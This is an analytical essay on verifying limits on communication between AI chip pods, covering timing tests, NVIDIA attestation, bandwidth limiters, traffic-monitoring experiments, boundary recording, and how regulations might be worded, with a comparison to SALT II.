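Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on computing speed in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. They send a GPU puzzles with fresh random numbers and time its answers. A GPU that must complete at least λ rounds per second passes if its rounds take no more than 1/λ seconds on average. They designed the method for cases where the verifier can trust neither the GPU nor the computer around it, and they describe the results as indicators, not proofs.

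A test of communication would need to change two details of the procedure. It averages only the rounds with valid answers, so a GPU that skipped most rounds and answered the others promptly would pass. It also allows the verifier to subtract a fixed allowance for network delay, so an owner whose real delay is shorter would get credit for the difference.

### What a slow result means

Suppose the 50 GB transfer takes 50 seconds instead. The chips may have a connection of only 1 GB/s, or the owner may have added a delay in software, sent the data through a slow port, or unplugged a faster cable before the test. The verifier can't tell these cases apart by repeating the test, since the owner can slow the transfer every time. Surprise tests don't help much either, because software could recognize a test and slow the transfer automatically.

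In symbols,

measured rate ≤ effective capability ≤ capacity of any cut between the chips

A test can raise the lower bound on communication capability, but this kind of test can't lower the upper bound. For example, two servers might exchange data at 40 GB/s in a test when their owner has declared a single 50 GB/s connection between them. If the declaration is complete, their capability is between 40 and 50 GB/s. If the owner has left out a second network card of the same speed, the servers could reach 100 GB/s, and the test would still have measured 40.

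Timing has the same limitation as evidence of where a chip is. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, describe round-trip time as "one-sided evidence". They send messages to a rented GPU's host from landmarks, which are computers at known places. A signal in fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, so if the reply takes ρ seconds, the GPU is no farther away than

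r = ½ × ρ × 200,000 km

The host can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than the signal can travel. A quick reply therefore shows that the GPU is near the landmark, but a slow reply could come from a GPU at any distance.

In Alpay and Alpay's test, 168 landmarks placed a B200 GPU within 44 kilometers of the data center where the provider said it was. The fastest reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which put the GPU within 79 kilometers of that landmark. The result was much weaker when the landmarks were far away. In a run with 30 distant landmarks, the tightest limit was 3,168 kilometers, and a machine supposedly in Sofia could equally have been in Reykjavik. A landmark with a wrong address can also mislead the verifier. Alpay and Alpay discarded one whose reported time was impossibly short, presumably because its registered location was wrong.

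A host can also pass the verifier's message to a different machine near the landmark and let that machine reply. Alpay and Alpay try to prevent this by fingerprinting the GPU with a map of how long each of its processor cores takes to reach different parts of its memory. The map distinguished two GPUs without error, though they were different models, which makes the task easier. But the map reaches the verifier through the host, so a machine with a copy could presumably send that. Alpay and Alpay don't describe the method as tamper-proof.

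Proving that two pods are each close to a different landmark can also prove that the pods are far apart. If each pod is within 79 kilometers of its landmark and the landmarks are 2,000 kilometers apart, then the pods are at least 1,842 kilometers apart. Data takes at least 9.2 milliseconds to travel that far in fiber, which is too long for tensor parallelism but not for data parallelism. The distance doesn't limit bandwidth, because the owner can lay as many fibers between the pods as the budget allows.

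In principle, a verifier could set an upper limit on a rate in a similar way, by keeping a chip's ports busy. If a chip can send 200 GB/s in total and demonstrably sends 190 GB/s to known chips, it has only 10 GB/s left for anything else at that moment. Real chips don't get that close to their rated speed. On DeepSeek's H800s, the 40 GB/s missing from NVLink's rated speed might be overhead or traffic to an undisclosed chip. The limit would also stop applying as soon as the chips resumed their normal workload.

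### Accounting for every connection

To prove that a pod can exchange data with the outside at a rate of at most X, a verifier needs to know what equipment is there. The verifier draws a boundary around the pod, lists everything that can carry data across it, and adds up the capacities. If the list is complete and the total is below X, the pod can't exceed X, whatever software the owner runs. The verifier doesn't have to map the rest of the data center or know what is at the other end of each cable.

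The lower the limit, the more equipment the verifier has to account for. Scher and Thiergart propose a limit of 1 megabit per second for a pod of 128 GPUs. An overlooked network card of 400 gigabits per second would exceed this 400,000 times over, but much slower equipment would also exceed it. Servers usually contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians restart or repair the machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, point out that this controller has its own network interface. A pod of 128 GPUs in servers of eight would contain 16 of these controllers. If each has a port of 1 gigabit per second, as is common, their combined capacity is 16,000 times the limit.

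Some of these ports also carry the attestation reports. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the GB200 switch tray, which holds NVLink switches, has one ordinary Ethernet socket for the management controller and two for the tray's own processor. Outsiders collect signed reports through these sockets. An inspector would have to find out how fast data from the GPUs could reach each socket, or make sure that a slow device limits traffic at every one.

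Scher and Thiergart accept that their limit needs physical checks. They suggest random inspections and cameras to detect changes to the connections. They would also monitor the supply chain for the approved slow cables, in case someone alters them to carry more data. A faster cable can look like an approved one, so the inspector has to know a cable's capacity as well as where it goes.

A building can hide a connection. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their design documents, including during construction, to rule out hidden rooms and piping, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). In a data center, the same kind of check could find a hidden room full of chips, and presumably a fiber duct that the owner left off the drawings. This check is much easier to do before the walls are closed.

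A complete list for each declared pod gives the verifier no information about pods the owner never declared. If a rule limits the total size of an owner's training runs, the inventory has to cover chips as well as connections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using suppliers' records, satellite and infrared images, and inspections of suspicious sites. Infrared images can show the heat of a large cluster, but not whether a fast cable connects it to a neighboring cluster.

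An inventory also goes out of date when someone plugs in a cable. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, as the IAEA's verification is, because no one can make it impossible for a government to tamper with equipment it owns. An owner could still break a seal and connect two pods, but the next inspector would find out. The at-most claim would then depend on how much training the owner could finish before the inspection. Monthly inspections may be enough if a forbidden run needs two months of fast communication, but not if it needs only a week.

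### The cable itself

An inspector can prove that a cable runs from A to B by identifying the two ports and following the cable by hand. This works for the copper cables and fibers in a rack, but not for links inside a circuit board, like the 64 traces in Google's Ironwood rack. For those, the inspector needs an X-ray or has to trust the manufacturer's drawings.

A relay hidden in the cable would make the claim false. Fast optical cables often have a chip at each end that cleans up and regenerates the signal, so a wiring rule would have to state whether these chips count as relays. Timing could help detect a hidden relay, as it helps with location. A signal takes about 10 nanoseconds to travel through two meters of cable, so a reply within a few dozen nanoseconds would leave little time for an ordinary switch to act. The ports themselves would have to measure this. DeepSeek reported 3,330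 nanoseconds for a small message over NVLink, more than 300 times as long as the signal spends in such a cable, so measurements made by ordinary software could easily miss a fast relay. An optical circuit switch would be even harder to detect, because it adds little delay beyond the time light takes to travel the extra distance.

Proving that no cable runs from A to B takes more work, but the work is finite. The inspector accounts for every port on A and confirms that none leads directly to B, without having to examine B or trace the data past the first device it reaches. This claim is much easier to prove than an at-most claim, but it is also much less useful because it stays true even when A and B are connected through a switch. The inspector relies on the manufacturer for the number of ports, and the claim may become false after the inspector leaves.

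### What NVIDIA's devices sign

Owners would prefer to prove all this remotely, with signed reports from the devices. NVIDIA has built such a system for confidential computing, which lets customers process private data on rented GPUs without letting the machine's owner read it. The system identifies GPUs and their software well but reports very little about their connections.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains how the GPU produces a report. NVIDIA builds a secret key into each chip. When the GPU starts, it combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, which it uses to sign the report. The report has room for 64 measurements, each containing a digest of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA, then compares the measurements with reference values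 downloaded from NVIDIA.

The software that checks the report turns it into a list of statements. In version 3.0, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 of these for each GPU, including its model, its identity, its driver version, and whether anyone has enabled its debugging functions. The only one about connections is an optional list of identifiers for the NVLink switches the GPU is connected to. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* has a matching entry for the GPUs connected to a switch. Version 2.0 had neither entry. No version has an entry for the speed of a link, the number of links to each switch, the type of cable, or anything about network cards.

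NVIDIA also supplies a program that checks a whole server of eight H100s and four switches. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes how the program verifies the GPUs, then the switches, and finally compares the connections with an expected configuration. In the example run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the server passes every stage. If all eight GPUs list the same four switches and all four switches list the same eight GPUs, a verifier has good evidence that at least one path exists between any two of the GPUs. This doesn't establish a data rate, because a GPU with one working link to each switch might well produce the same list as a GPU with several.

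The same evidence does not help prove an at-most claim. A server with eight InfiniBand cards and a server with none could both pass, although only the first could join a large cluster. The signed measurements of the GB200 switch tray have a similar limit. According to NVIDIA's table, they cover firmware, the configuration of a programmable chip, and the software and settings with which the tray's processor starts, but not what someone has plugged into the tray.

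Anyone who requests a report from the tray can make sure it is new by including a random number, which the tray signs along with the measurements. If the request doesn't include one, the management controller generates its own, and an outsider then can't rule out that the owner sent an old report from before a change to the machine.

A GPU's accurate report of its neighbor doesn't prove that a bare cable connects them. The GPU lists a switch because it has received that switch's identifier, and it would receive the same identifier if the owner had placed a relay between them that passes on every bit unchanged. Encryption hides the data from the relay and exposes any change to the data, but it doesn't reveal the relay, which can forward everything without reading or changing it.

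The relay does no harm for NVIDIA's purposes. NVIDIA normally treats NVLink and its switches as untrusted, so data should cross them only in encrypted form. The H100's eight-GPU mode is an exception, leaving NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Blackwell hardware encrypts NVLink traffic as well, and the GPU releases the keys only after the verifier's checks succeed. A customer whose data is encrypted all the way has no reason to care whether it went through a cable or a relay, but a regulator enforcing a wiring rule does.

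NVIDIA's engineers are working on part of this problem. In the summary of a conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) list binding separate components together to prevent relay and substitution attacks as an open challenge. They also discuss how to verify dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. NVIDIA now advertises confidential computing across the Vera Rubin rack, which could eventually give a verifier a signed list of all 72 GPUs. That list would still leave out the rack's network cards unless NVIDIA included them too.

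Ansari notes that the H100 has counters for its own NVLink and PCIe bandwidth, but that NVIDIA designed them for debugging and software outside the chip can access them. Monfared and colleagues warn that an owner with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress such counters. NVIDIA says that in Fleet Intelligence, its service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, an agent on the owner's machine collects the NVLink and network figures, while the GPU's signature covers the integrity of the GPU itself. In the full confidential mode, NVIDIA switches the performance counters off because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is doing. A verifier therefore can't currently combine the strongest attestation with readings from those counters.

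If every port on the boundary of a pod counted its traffic and signed the total, the owner could prove that the pod had sent no more than a certain amount in a month, even if it could have sent more. The verifier would still need to know that the list of ports was complete.

All of these reports also depend on trust in NVIDIA, which issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and runs the service that announces revoked certificates. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a processor and its NVIDIA GPUs together, but even an independent service relies on the keys that NVIDIA puts in the chips. This dependence on NVIDIA may be acceptable to an American regulator but not to the Chinese government.

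Nertney and Mandakolathur also exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from what confidential computing protects against. NVIDIA had in mind a customer worried about a cloud provider's staff or software. Under a rule on connections, the party with a reason to cheat may be a large company or a state with the chips in its own building, laboratory equipment and plenty of time. Monfared and colleagues cite recent work that broke confidential computing's protection at low cost.

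### Which claim an owner needs

| Claim | Evidence that suffices | Whom the verifier must trust | How the claim can still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cable runs from A to B | An inspector follows it between identified ports | The inspector, and the makers of the cable and boards | A relay is hidden inside |
| No cable runs from A to B | An inspector accounts for every port on A | The inspector, and the maker for the number of ports | A has an unlisted port, or someone adds a cable later |
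| A and B can exchange at least X | A transfer of new data between identified chips at X or faster | Whoever vouches for the chips' keys and software | A third chip stood in for B, or the owner has since changed the machine |
| A and B can't exchange more than X | A complete list of what crosses a boundary between them, with a total capacity of X or less | Inspectors, equipment makers, and whoever guards the site between visits | The list omits a connection, or a port is faster than its rating |

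Companies that rent out clusters need at-least claims, which state that the chips can communicate at a given rate or faster. The provider gains by overstating that rate, and the customer can expose the overstatement with a test that takes a few seconds. Alpay and Alpay wrote for a customer who fears that the provider has substituted a cheaper GPU or moved the job to another country. Market demand for this evidence helps explain why the tools for it are much further along than the tools for at-most claims.

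Under most of the rules on AI chips, owners gain by understating how well their chips are connected. An owner who tells a regulator that two halls of chips are separate clusters has to show that the data rate between them is at most some limit. A fast test result would refute that claim, but the regulator can't accept a slow result as evidence for it, because the owner has an incentive to slow the test. The regulator has to ask for the inventory of physical links instead.

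A reporting rule needs both kinds of claim. Suppose an owner declares a cluster of 5,000 GPUs and proves that they can all exchange data quickly. The cluster would pass the same test if the owner had another 5,000 GPUs across the street, connected to it by a fiber under the road. The regulator is concerned about those undeclared GPUs, and the only way to address that concern is to check what leaves the building.

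This may frustrate an honest company that runs separate pods for its customers, because no number of transfers can prove that the pods are separate. The company has to give someone ongoing access to inspect its cables, ports and management network, and it may have to reveal a data center layout that it regards as a trade secret. A company that wants credit for a fast cluster can prove its claim remotely, without revealing its layout.

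## What happened when limits on links were designed and tested?

Since 2024, several groups have designed ways to keep a pod of AI chips separate from other pods while leaving it useful. Some would build the limit into the chips, others into the surrounding network. Most of these designs exist only on paper, but two groups tested parts of the idea on real hardware in 2026.

### Limits inside the chip

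In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed the pod under the name "fixed set". O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, describe how the chips could enforce it. The manufacturer would authorize each chip to exchange data only with the others in its pod. Each chip would have a root of trust, which is protected hardware that the owner can't reprogram. The chip would use it to check for altered firmware or extra chips, and would stop working if it found either.

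The owner of a fixed set of chips can't easily replace a broken one, because the replacement isn't on the list of chips in the set. Chips in large clusters fail often enough to make this a real problem. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether there is a secure way to update the list.

The adjustable cap limits only how many partners each chip accepts, so it doesn't need a fixed list. The chips regularly check the current limit and drop connections if the regulator has lowered it.

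Limiting how many other chips each chip can communicate with doesn't necessarily limit the size of the cluster. When chips average their gradients by passing them around a ring, each chip communicates with only two others, but the average includes every chip's gradients. An Ironwood TPU has six immediate neighbors in a machine of up to 9,216 chips, so a cap of six that counted only immediate neighbors would allow the whole machine. To limit the cluster, the regulator has to authorize closed groups, so that if A may exchange data with B and B with C, all three count toward the same total. This is much like a fixed set whose membership the regulator can change.

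It is also unclear which equipment should do the checking. Management software can already show an operator how a whole cluster is connected, but an owner could easily tamper with it. Chips, network cards and switches are harder to alter, but they have information only about the devices directly attached to them.

One solution O'Gara and colleagues suggest is to encrypt everything that leaves a chip. Whoever issues the keys then decides which chips can read each other's data. A switch or a server can relay the data, but only a chip with the right key can use it, so the route no longer matters. The H100 already has the hardware to encrypt its PCIe traffic. Chips without such hardware could instead require proof of identity at random moments, which would probably be less secure.

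Encryption doesn't help if the owner compromises a few chips. Two pods could each train their own copy of a model, and the compromised chips could carry the averaged gradients between them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod of 128 H100s needs 131 GB/s to train Llama 3.1 405B in the ordinary way. Three compromised chips per pod, each with a 50 GB/s network card, could carry that much. If the pods synchronized rarely, one compromised chip per pod would be more than enough. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this makes cheating much easier than under a mechanism that forced the owner to compromise every chip.

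### Limits in the network

Scher and Thiergart propose leaving the chips unchanged and slowing the pod's connection to the outside. A switch would briefly restore full speed so the owner can load a new model. Inspectors would have to confirm that the switch stays at low speed the rest of the time and that no cable bypasses it. Scher and Thiergart expect this to require only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the developer's code, but the verifier would need physical access to the site.

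An owner could also use the full-speed periods to synchronize training, so the switch would be safer if it allowed full speed only for incoming data. A pod can receive a new model without sending anything back, but it has to send out its own updates to take part in training.

Amodo Design, a company that develops equipment for verifying agreements on AI, carried out the first of the two hardware tests. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it built a prototype in 2026 that limits the bandwidth of a tray, one of the removable shelves in a rack. The prototype uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors, so it can slow traffic without relying on the server's main processor. Sarbakysh and Moskvin count the prototype as a success.

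In a rack like NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, however, GPUs in different trays also exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network cards. A limit on the cards would restrict traffic between racks but leave the 72 GPUs in each rack connected at full speed. Much work also remains before anyone could deploy such a limiter. *Fides*, an open-source testbed for verification software, reports that Amodo's own review of the field lists "New TAP types & bandwidth limits" as not started, which presumably refers to finished equipment.

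Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a more elaborate design, which the company is now prototyping. The design groups GPUs into pods, each a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200s. A traffic shaper, a device that holds data to a set rate, limits each rack to 1 gigabit per second (0.125 GB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router sends each user's request to a randomly chosen pod, and pods accept data only through this router.

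Random routing lowers the effective capability between two pods without changing any cable. With 100 pods, data reaches its intended pod on average once in 100 attempts, so a 1 gigabit per second connection delivers only about 10 megabits per second of useful data. This seriously hinders pipeline parallelism, in which only the pods that hold the next layers can use a given set of activations. It hinders data parallelism much less, because every pod needs the same averaged update.

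Lucid relies on the size of the rack's memory to prevent data parallelism. The rack has 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to run a model with 6 trillion parameters. Training a model ten times as large takes at least 480 terabytes, the memory of 36 racks, so no single pod could hold a copy. Lucid estimates that training the larger model under these restrictions would require at least 350 times as many GPU-hours as usual. This estimate comes from an analysis that Lucid had an AI system produce, and it depends on the bandwidth cap. With a cap of 10 gigabits per second, the factor would be 35.

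The design does much less to prevent training of smaller models. One rack has enough memory to train Llama 3.1 405B. With the compression and the interval between exchanges used for Covenant-72B, a pod of 128 H100s would have to send about 60 MB/s to train the Llama model, half of what Lucid's cap allows. A rack of GB200s is faster and would need to send more, but far less than 350 times as much. Lucid acknowledges that its assurance is weaker for models below the current frontier.

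Lucid's cap is a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's 1 megabit per second, largely because it leaves room for images. Lucid calculates that a rack could receive 30 to 60 MB/s if users sent it mostly images. Developers would also have to reorganize their services, since a pod could only run models. If a model needed to search the web or run code, a program outside the pod would have to do it and send back the result as a new request.

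| Design | What it limits | What enforces the limit | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Which chips can connect, and the bandwidth out of the group | The chips | The owner can't compromise even a few chips |
| Adjustable cap | How many chips can connect | The chips, with a regulator's authorization | The same, and that the authorized groups are closed |
| Pod with an inspected switch | Bandwidth out of the pod | Slow connections and the switch | No cable bypasses the switch |
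| Network processors in each tray | Bandwidth through the tray's network cards | The processors on the cards | No fast connection bypasses the cards |
| Rack with random routing | Bandwidth out of the rack, and the choice of destination | A traffic shaper and a router | The forbidden model is too large for one rack, and no cable bypasses the router |

### Two servers in July 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether the traffic between servers distinguishes training from inference. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs, and connected them over 100-gigabit Ethernet, which carries 12.5 GB/s. These A100s had no NVLink, so the two GPUs in a server communicated over PCIe at about 32 GB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put this at a twentieth of the usual NVLink speed, but they compare a one-way figure with a two-way one. When both are measured the same way, PCIe is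 about a ninth as fast.

A program on each server collected readings from the traffic counters every 15 seconds and sent them to a central database. The database raised an alarm if traffic between the servers exceeded 1 MB/s or totaled more than 2 GB in an hour.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo, synchronizing every 500 steps | Spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s, with almost nothing in between |
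| Generating images | Peaks near 0.0007 GB/s (700 KB/s) |
| Generating text | About 0.00001 GB/s (10 KB/s) |

The training runs adjusted Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin divided each model's parameters among all four GPUs, so the servers had to exchange parameters as well as gradients at every step. Training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text generation. Video generation produced less traffic than image generation, because the GPUs computed for a long time before they had anything to send.

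The image test came closest to a false alarm. The servers received only one request every two seconds, yet traffic peaked at 70% of the threshold, so a busier server could exceed it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also calculate that a rack of 72 current GPUs running the language model DeepSeek-R1 would send and receive up to 1.4 MB/s of text. A threshold of 1 MB/s may therefore suit two A100s, but it would be too low for a modern rack.

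Loading a model exceeded the threshold every time. Llama 2 70B, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin used for text, takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter and would need about 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. They suggest allowing rare bursts, or having a server that the verifier trusts check every model before passing it on.

They tried to evade the alarm with DiLoCo, which cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 GB, but the spikes were still at least 150 times the threshold and set off the alarm. The experiment tested an alarm rather than a hard limit, which would have been less effective against DiLoCo. The ordinary training run sent its 10 terabytes in roughly 80 minutes at 2 GB/s. Under a 1 MB/s limit, that would have taken almost four months, while DiLoCo's 100 GB would have taken 28 hours. The owner could still have finished training, about 20 times as slowly as with an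 unrestricted network.

A more determined owner might have avoided the alarm by compressing the updates, which basic DiLoCo doesn't do. The compression used for Covenant-72B would have reduced 100 GB to about 1.4 GB. Spread evenly over 80 minutes, that is 0.3 MB/s, which is below both thresholds. But nobody has shown that updates still compress so well after 500 local steps. Covenant's participants took only 30 steps between exchanges, and at that interval the average would be nearly 5 MB/s, enough to trigger the alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their attempt as naive, and say they don't know whether a dangerous training run could work with much less traffic.

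They also left out reinforcement learning and LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adjusts a small number of added parameters instead of the whole model and so requires exchanging much less data.

### Every link, and genuine readings

The rule in this experiment applied to the data the servers actually exchanged. The Ethernet cable between them could carry 12.5 GB/s throughout, so the owner would have broken a capability rule with a 1 MB/s limit even while generating text. Measuring traffic lets the owner keep a fast network and use very little of it, but the verifier needs reliable readings for as long as the rule applies.

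Sarbakysh and Moskvin's procedure requires the owner to give assurances that the monitoring program covers every link between the servers and that nobody has altered its readings. Their prototype could not support either assurance. It covered only the main Ethernet card and PCIe, and left out the management network and any other network cards. It also ran on the owner's servers, and they call it "trivially spoofable". An owner could also have sent data between two readings, at least until the hourly total reached 2 GB.

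Better hardware can help with the second assurance. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest having a security chip sign the readings, which would make them harder for the owner to falsify. Lucid proposes that each side build its own traffic shaper and that the two sides install them in series. Data can then move no faster than the slower device allows, so neither side has to trust the other's equipment.

None of this provides the first assurance, which requires the same inventory of physical connections as any claim that something is at most a given amount. Lucid's design therefore includes cameras, spot checks, and an inspection inside every GPU server for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones.

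Experts have not yet made a serious attempt to defeat any of these limits. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month program in which one team builds a system that includes a traffic shaper and another team tries to break it. The paper cites Amodo's judgment that this kind of testing is among the least developed parts of the field.

### Recording what crosses the boundary

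A verifier can also leave the connections between chips unrestricted and record everything that enters or leaves the data center. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a gateway to make this record at sites with 100,000 chips or more. They have not built it, but they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

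The gateway computes a digest of each piece of data that crosses the boundary and sends only the digest to the verifier. The owner stores the data itself. Later, the verifier picks some of the digests at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the declared model would have produced that output. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

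1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an owner who has falsified one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

The owner needs to know that the gateway sends the verifier only digests. A passive optical splitter divides the light in a fiber into two identical copies, so the owner gets a copy of everything the verifier receives. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side built.

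An owner might try to hide data in parts of the traffic that the digests don't cover, such as the freely chosen numbers in each message's header or the message's exact timing. The gateway therefore replaces those numbers with random ones that the two sides generate together, and sends each message on at a time the owner can't control.

These measures make it difficult to take the results of a secret training run out of the building, but they don't prevent the run. They also work only if every line out of the building goes through the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone else is monitoring the site for hidden connections. Boundary recording therefore depends on a complete list of outside connections just as much as a speed limit does.

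*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026), an ICML paper, turns such a record back into a limit on a data rate by measuring how well an approved computation predicts each token that left the data center. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry 17 bits of hidden information if the verifier cannot predict it at all, but only one bit if repeating the computation leaves two equally likely candidates. At one bit per token, a pod that writes 8,000 tokens per second could leak at most 1 KB/s, and would need about 26 years to leak a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A data center with 100 such pods could do it in about three months.

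A recording system gives stronger evidence than a speed limit but requires more from both sides. GPUs don't always produce exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation, so developers may have to change their software. They also have to trust the secure facility with their models and their users' data. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes keeping that facility physically disconnected from other networks. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish that a computation was correct without revealing the data, might eventually replace it. A speed limit requires measuring only the volume of traffic, so all the traffic can stay encrypted.

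How the data is packaged matters more for a speed limit. According to Cankaya and colleagues, chat services usually send each token separately, with about 200 bytes of formatting around it. Scher and Thiergart allowed 17 bits for each token. At 8,000 tokens per second, the formatting alone takes up 1.6 MB/s, almost 13 times their proposed limit. To stay under the limit, the owner would have to send bare tokens out of the pod and add the formatting outside.

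Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices recording traffic at the edge of a data center would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data center, compared with 0.2% to 1.5% for devices recording traffic inside it. Internal devices could capture gradients and expose a training run while it was in progress. But two servers under the same switch can exchange data without sending it higher up the network, so a device installed above that switch would miss it.

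## Should a rule name the wire, the port or the rate?

Every limit that engineers have designed or tested relies on a complete list of physical connections, even when the limit is a data rate. This is the best argument for writing the rule about the connections. An inspector can also follow a cable by hand and seal both ends. The owner's technicians know whether a cable is allowed before they plug it in, and no software update changes the answer. Nobody has to decide how efficiently two halls of chips must be able to train together to count as connected.

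An owner who wants to train across two halls doesn't need a direct cable between chips. The 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack have no direct cables between them, yet they exchange data at full NVLink speed. A drafter could widen a wiring rule to cover any connection that leaves a hall. That would include switches and relays, but also the port technicians use to restart a broken server and the line that carries customers' questions. A hall with no connections is useless for running models, so the drafter would have to exempt some. The obvious exemption is for connections too slow to matter, but that would put a data rate in the rule. A wiring rule can omit a data rate only where the owner needs no connection, as with spare chips in a warehouse.

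A port rule can be enforced without visiting the data center, because the manufacturer decides how many ports a chip has, and no arrangement of switches can move data out of the chip faster than those ports allow. For a government that loses track of chips once they leave the country, a port rule may be the only practical option of the three.

A port rule is weak because it applies to one chip at a time. To hold a pod of 128 chips to 1 megabit per second, the limit Scher and Thiergart suggest, it would have to stop each chip from sending more than about 1 kilobyte per second. If the same limit applied to receiving data, filling a Rubin's memory would take nine years. Any port limit that leaves a chip usable is therefore much too high to isolate pods from each other. A stricter limit would also hurt owners who never train models, because running a very large model takes many chips with fast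 connections between them. Limiting only the ports that lead out of a pod would avoid both problems, but the regulator would still have to inspect the building unless the manufacturer sets up the pod, as in O'Gara and colleagues' fixed set.

Only the capability rule limits what the regulator is worried about. It applies equally to a cable, a switch or a future protocol. The right number keeps changing, and estimates for a single model differ by a factor of ten thousand. But the alternatives also go out of date. In 2009 the United States raised its limit on equipment that connects computers, and a rule that named NVLink would need rewriting once owners moved to Ultra Accelerator Link.

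The objection that nobody can prove a fast route doesn't exist is harder to answer. Proving that a pod meets a rate limit requires a list of everything that crosses its boundary, but so does enforcing a wiring rule broad enough to catch relays. Once inspectors have that list, adding up the speeds is little extra work. An owner who can't produce the list would have trouble under either rule.

A capability rule can also put an owner in breach without any change to the owner's equipment. A network operator might upgrade a nearby switch, or new software might use routes that used to be idle, as the software by Shen and colleagues does. The regulator can reduce this risk by judging the pod on the rated capacity of the hardware at its boundary, which neither new software nor a nearby switch upgrade can raise.

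### Clear in advance or fitted to the purpose

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of settling a law's details before and after people act. A rule, like a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles them in advance. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court or an official to settle them when judging what someone has done. Rules usually cost more to write, because lawmakers have to work out details for cases that may never arise. Standards usually cost more to follow and enforce, because drivers and judges have to work out the details every time. A rule is therefore more likely to cost less overall when the same situation comes up often. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

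A wiring test or a capability test can be written as either a rule or a standard. Kaplow separates when a law's content is set from how complex the law is. "No pod may send more than 1 megabit per second" is a rule, although measuring compliance is complicated. "No two pods may be able to train together" is a standard for the same quantity, and a ban on "unduly close" wiring would be a standard about cables. MIRI's draft treaty contains both a rule that limits bandwidth and a standard that refers more vaguely to chips that work together.

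Kaplow wrote about law in general, but his reasoning seems to support different tests for chip exports and large data centers. Exporters ship large numbers of identical chips, so a port limit that they can check against a data sheet saves work on every shipment. Data centers large enough to train a leading model are few and differ from one another, so officials can reasonably examine each one.

Evaders can also use a published number to see how far they can go. NVIDIA designed the A800 and H800 to stay below one. A standard with no fixed number makes such designs riskier, but honest owners then have to build a multibillion-dollar data center before they learn whether it is legal. The usual compromise is a clear number backed by a vaguer clause against evasion.

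### Bombers under SALT II

Governments have faced the same problem with other machines, and three of the laws they wrote are worth comparing with a rule on chips. None of these laws concerns computing, so any lessons for chips are inferences.

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), the arms control agreement known as SALT II, capped each side's missile launchers and heavy bombers at a combined 2,400. It defines heavy bombers partly by naming the existing types, which were the B-52 and B-1 on the American side and the Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev on the Soviet side. The definition also covers any future type that can carry out the same mission "in a manner similar or superior", under criteria to be agreed later by a joint commission. In Kaplow's terms, the list is a rule and the clause about future types is a standard.

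The negotiators then had to deal with aircraft that looked like bombers but weren't. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers. The treaty counted an aircraft of a bomber type as a bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences" indicating that it could not do a bomber's job. The other side had to be able to verify these differences by national technical means, meaning satellites and other equipment that a country operates without entering the other's territory. The Soviet Union promised to give these tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

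The legal test was therefore what the aircraft could do, and visible hardware was the evidence. The owner also had to make the difference visible. The owner of a pod of chips could do the equivalent by leaving out the network cards and letting an inspector see the empty slots.

The treaty accepted weaker evidence in some cases. A B-52 without long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from one that carried them, even if the difference didn't affect what the aircraft could do. Such a difference shows an observer what the owner claims about the aircraft, much as a colored cable might in a data center, but it wouldn't slow down an owner who decided to cheat.

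SALT II also used a standard of proof that suits data rates. If a country had flown a cruise missile farther than 600 kilometers even once, every missile of that type counted as long-range. Short test flights didn't prove that a missile was short-range. A shorter-range missile was exempt only if its design looked different from the outside. Similarly, one fast transfer between two pods proves that they can communicate at that rate, but a slow transfer doesn't prove that they can't.

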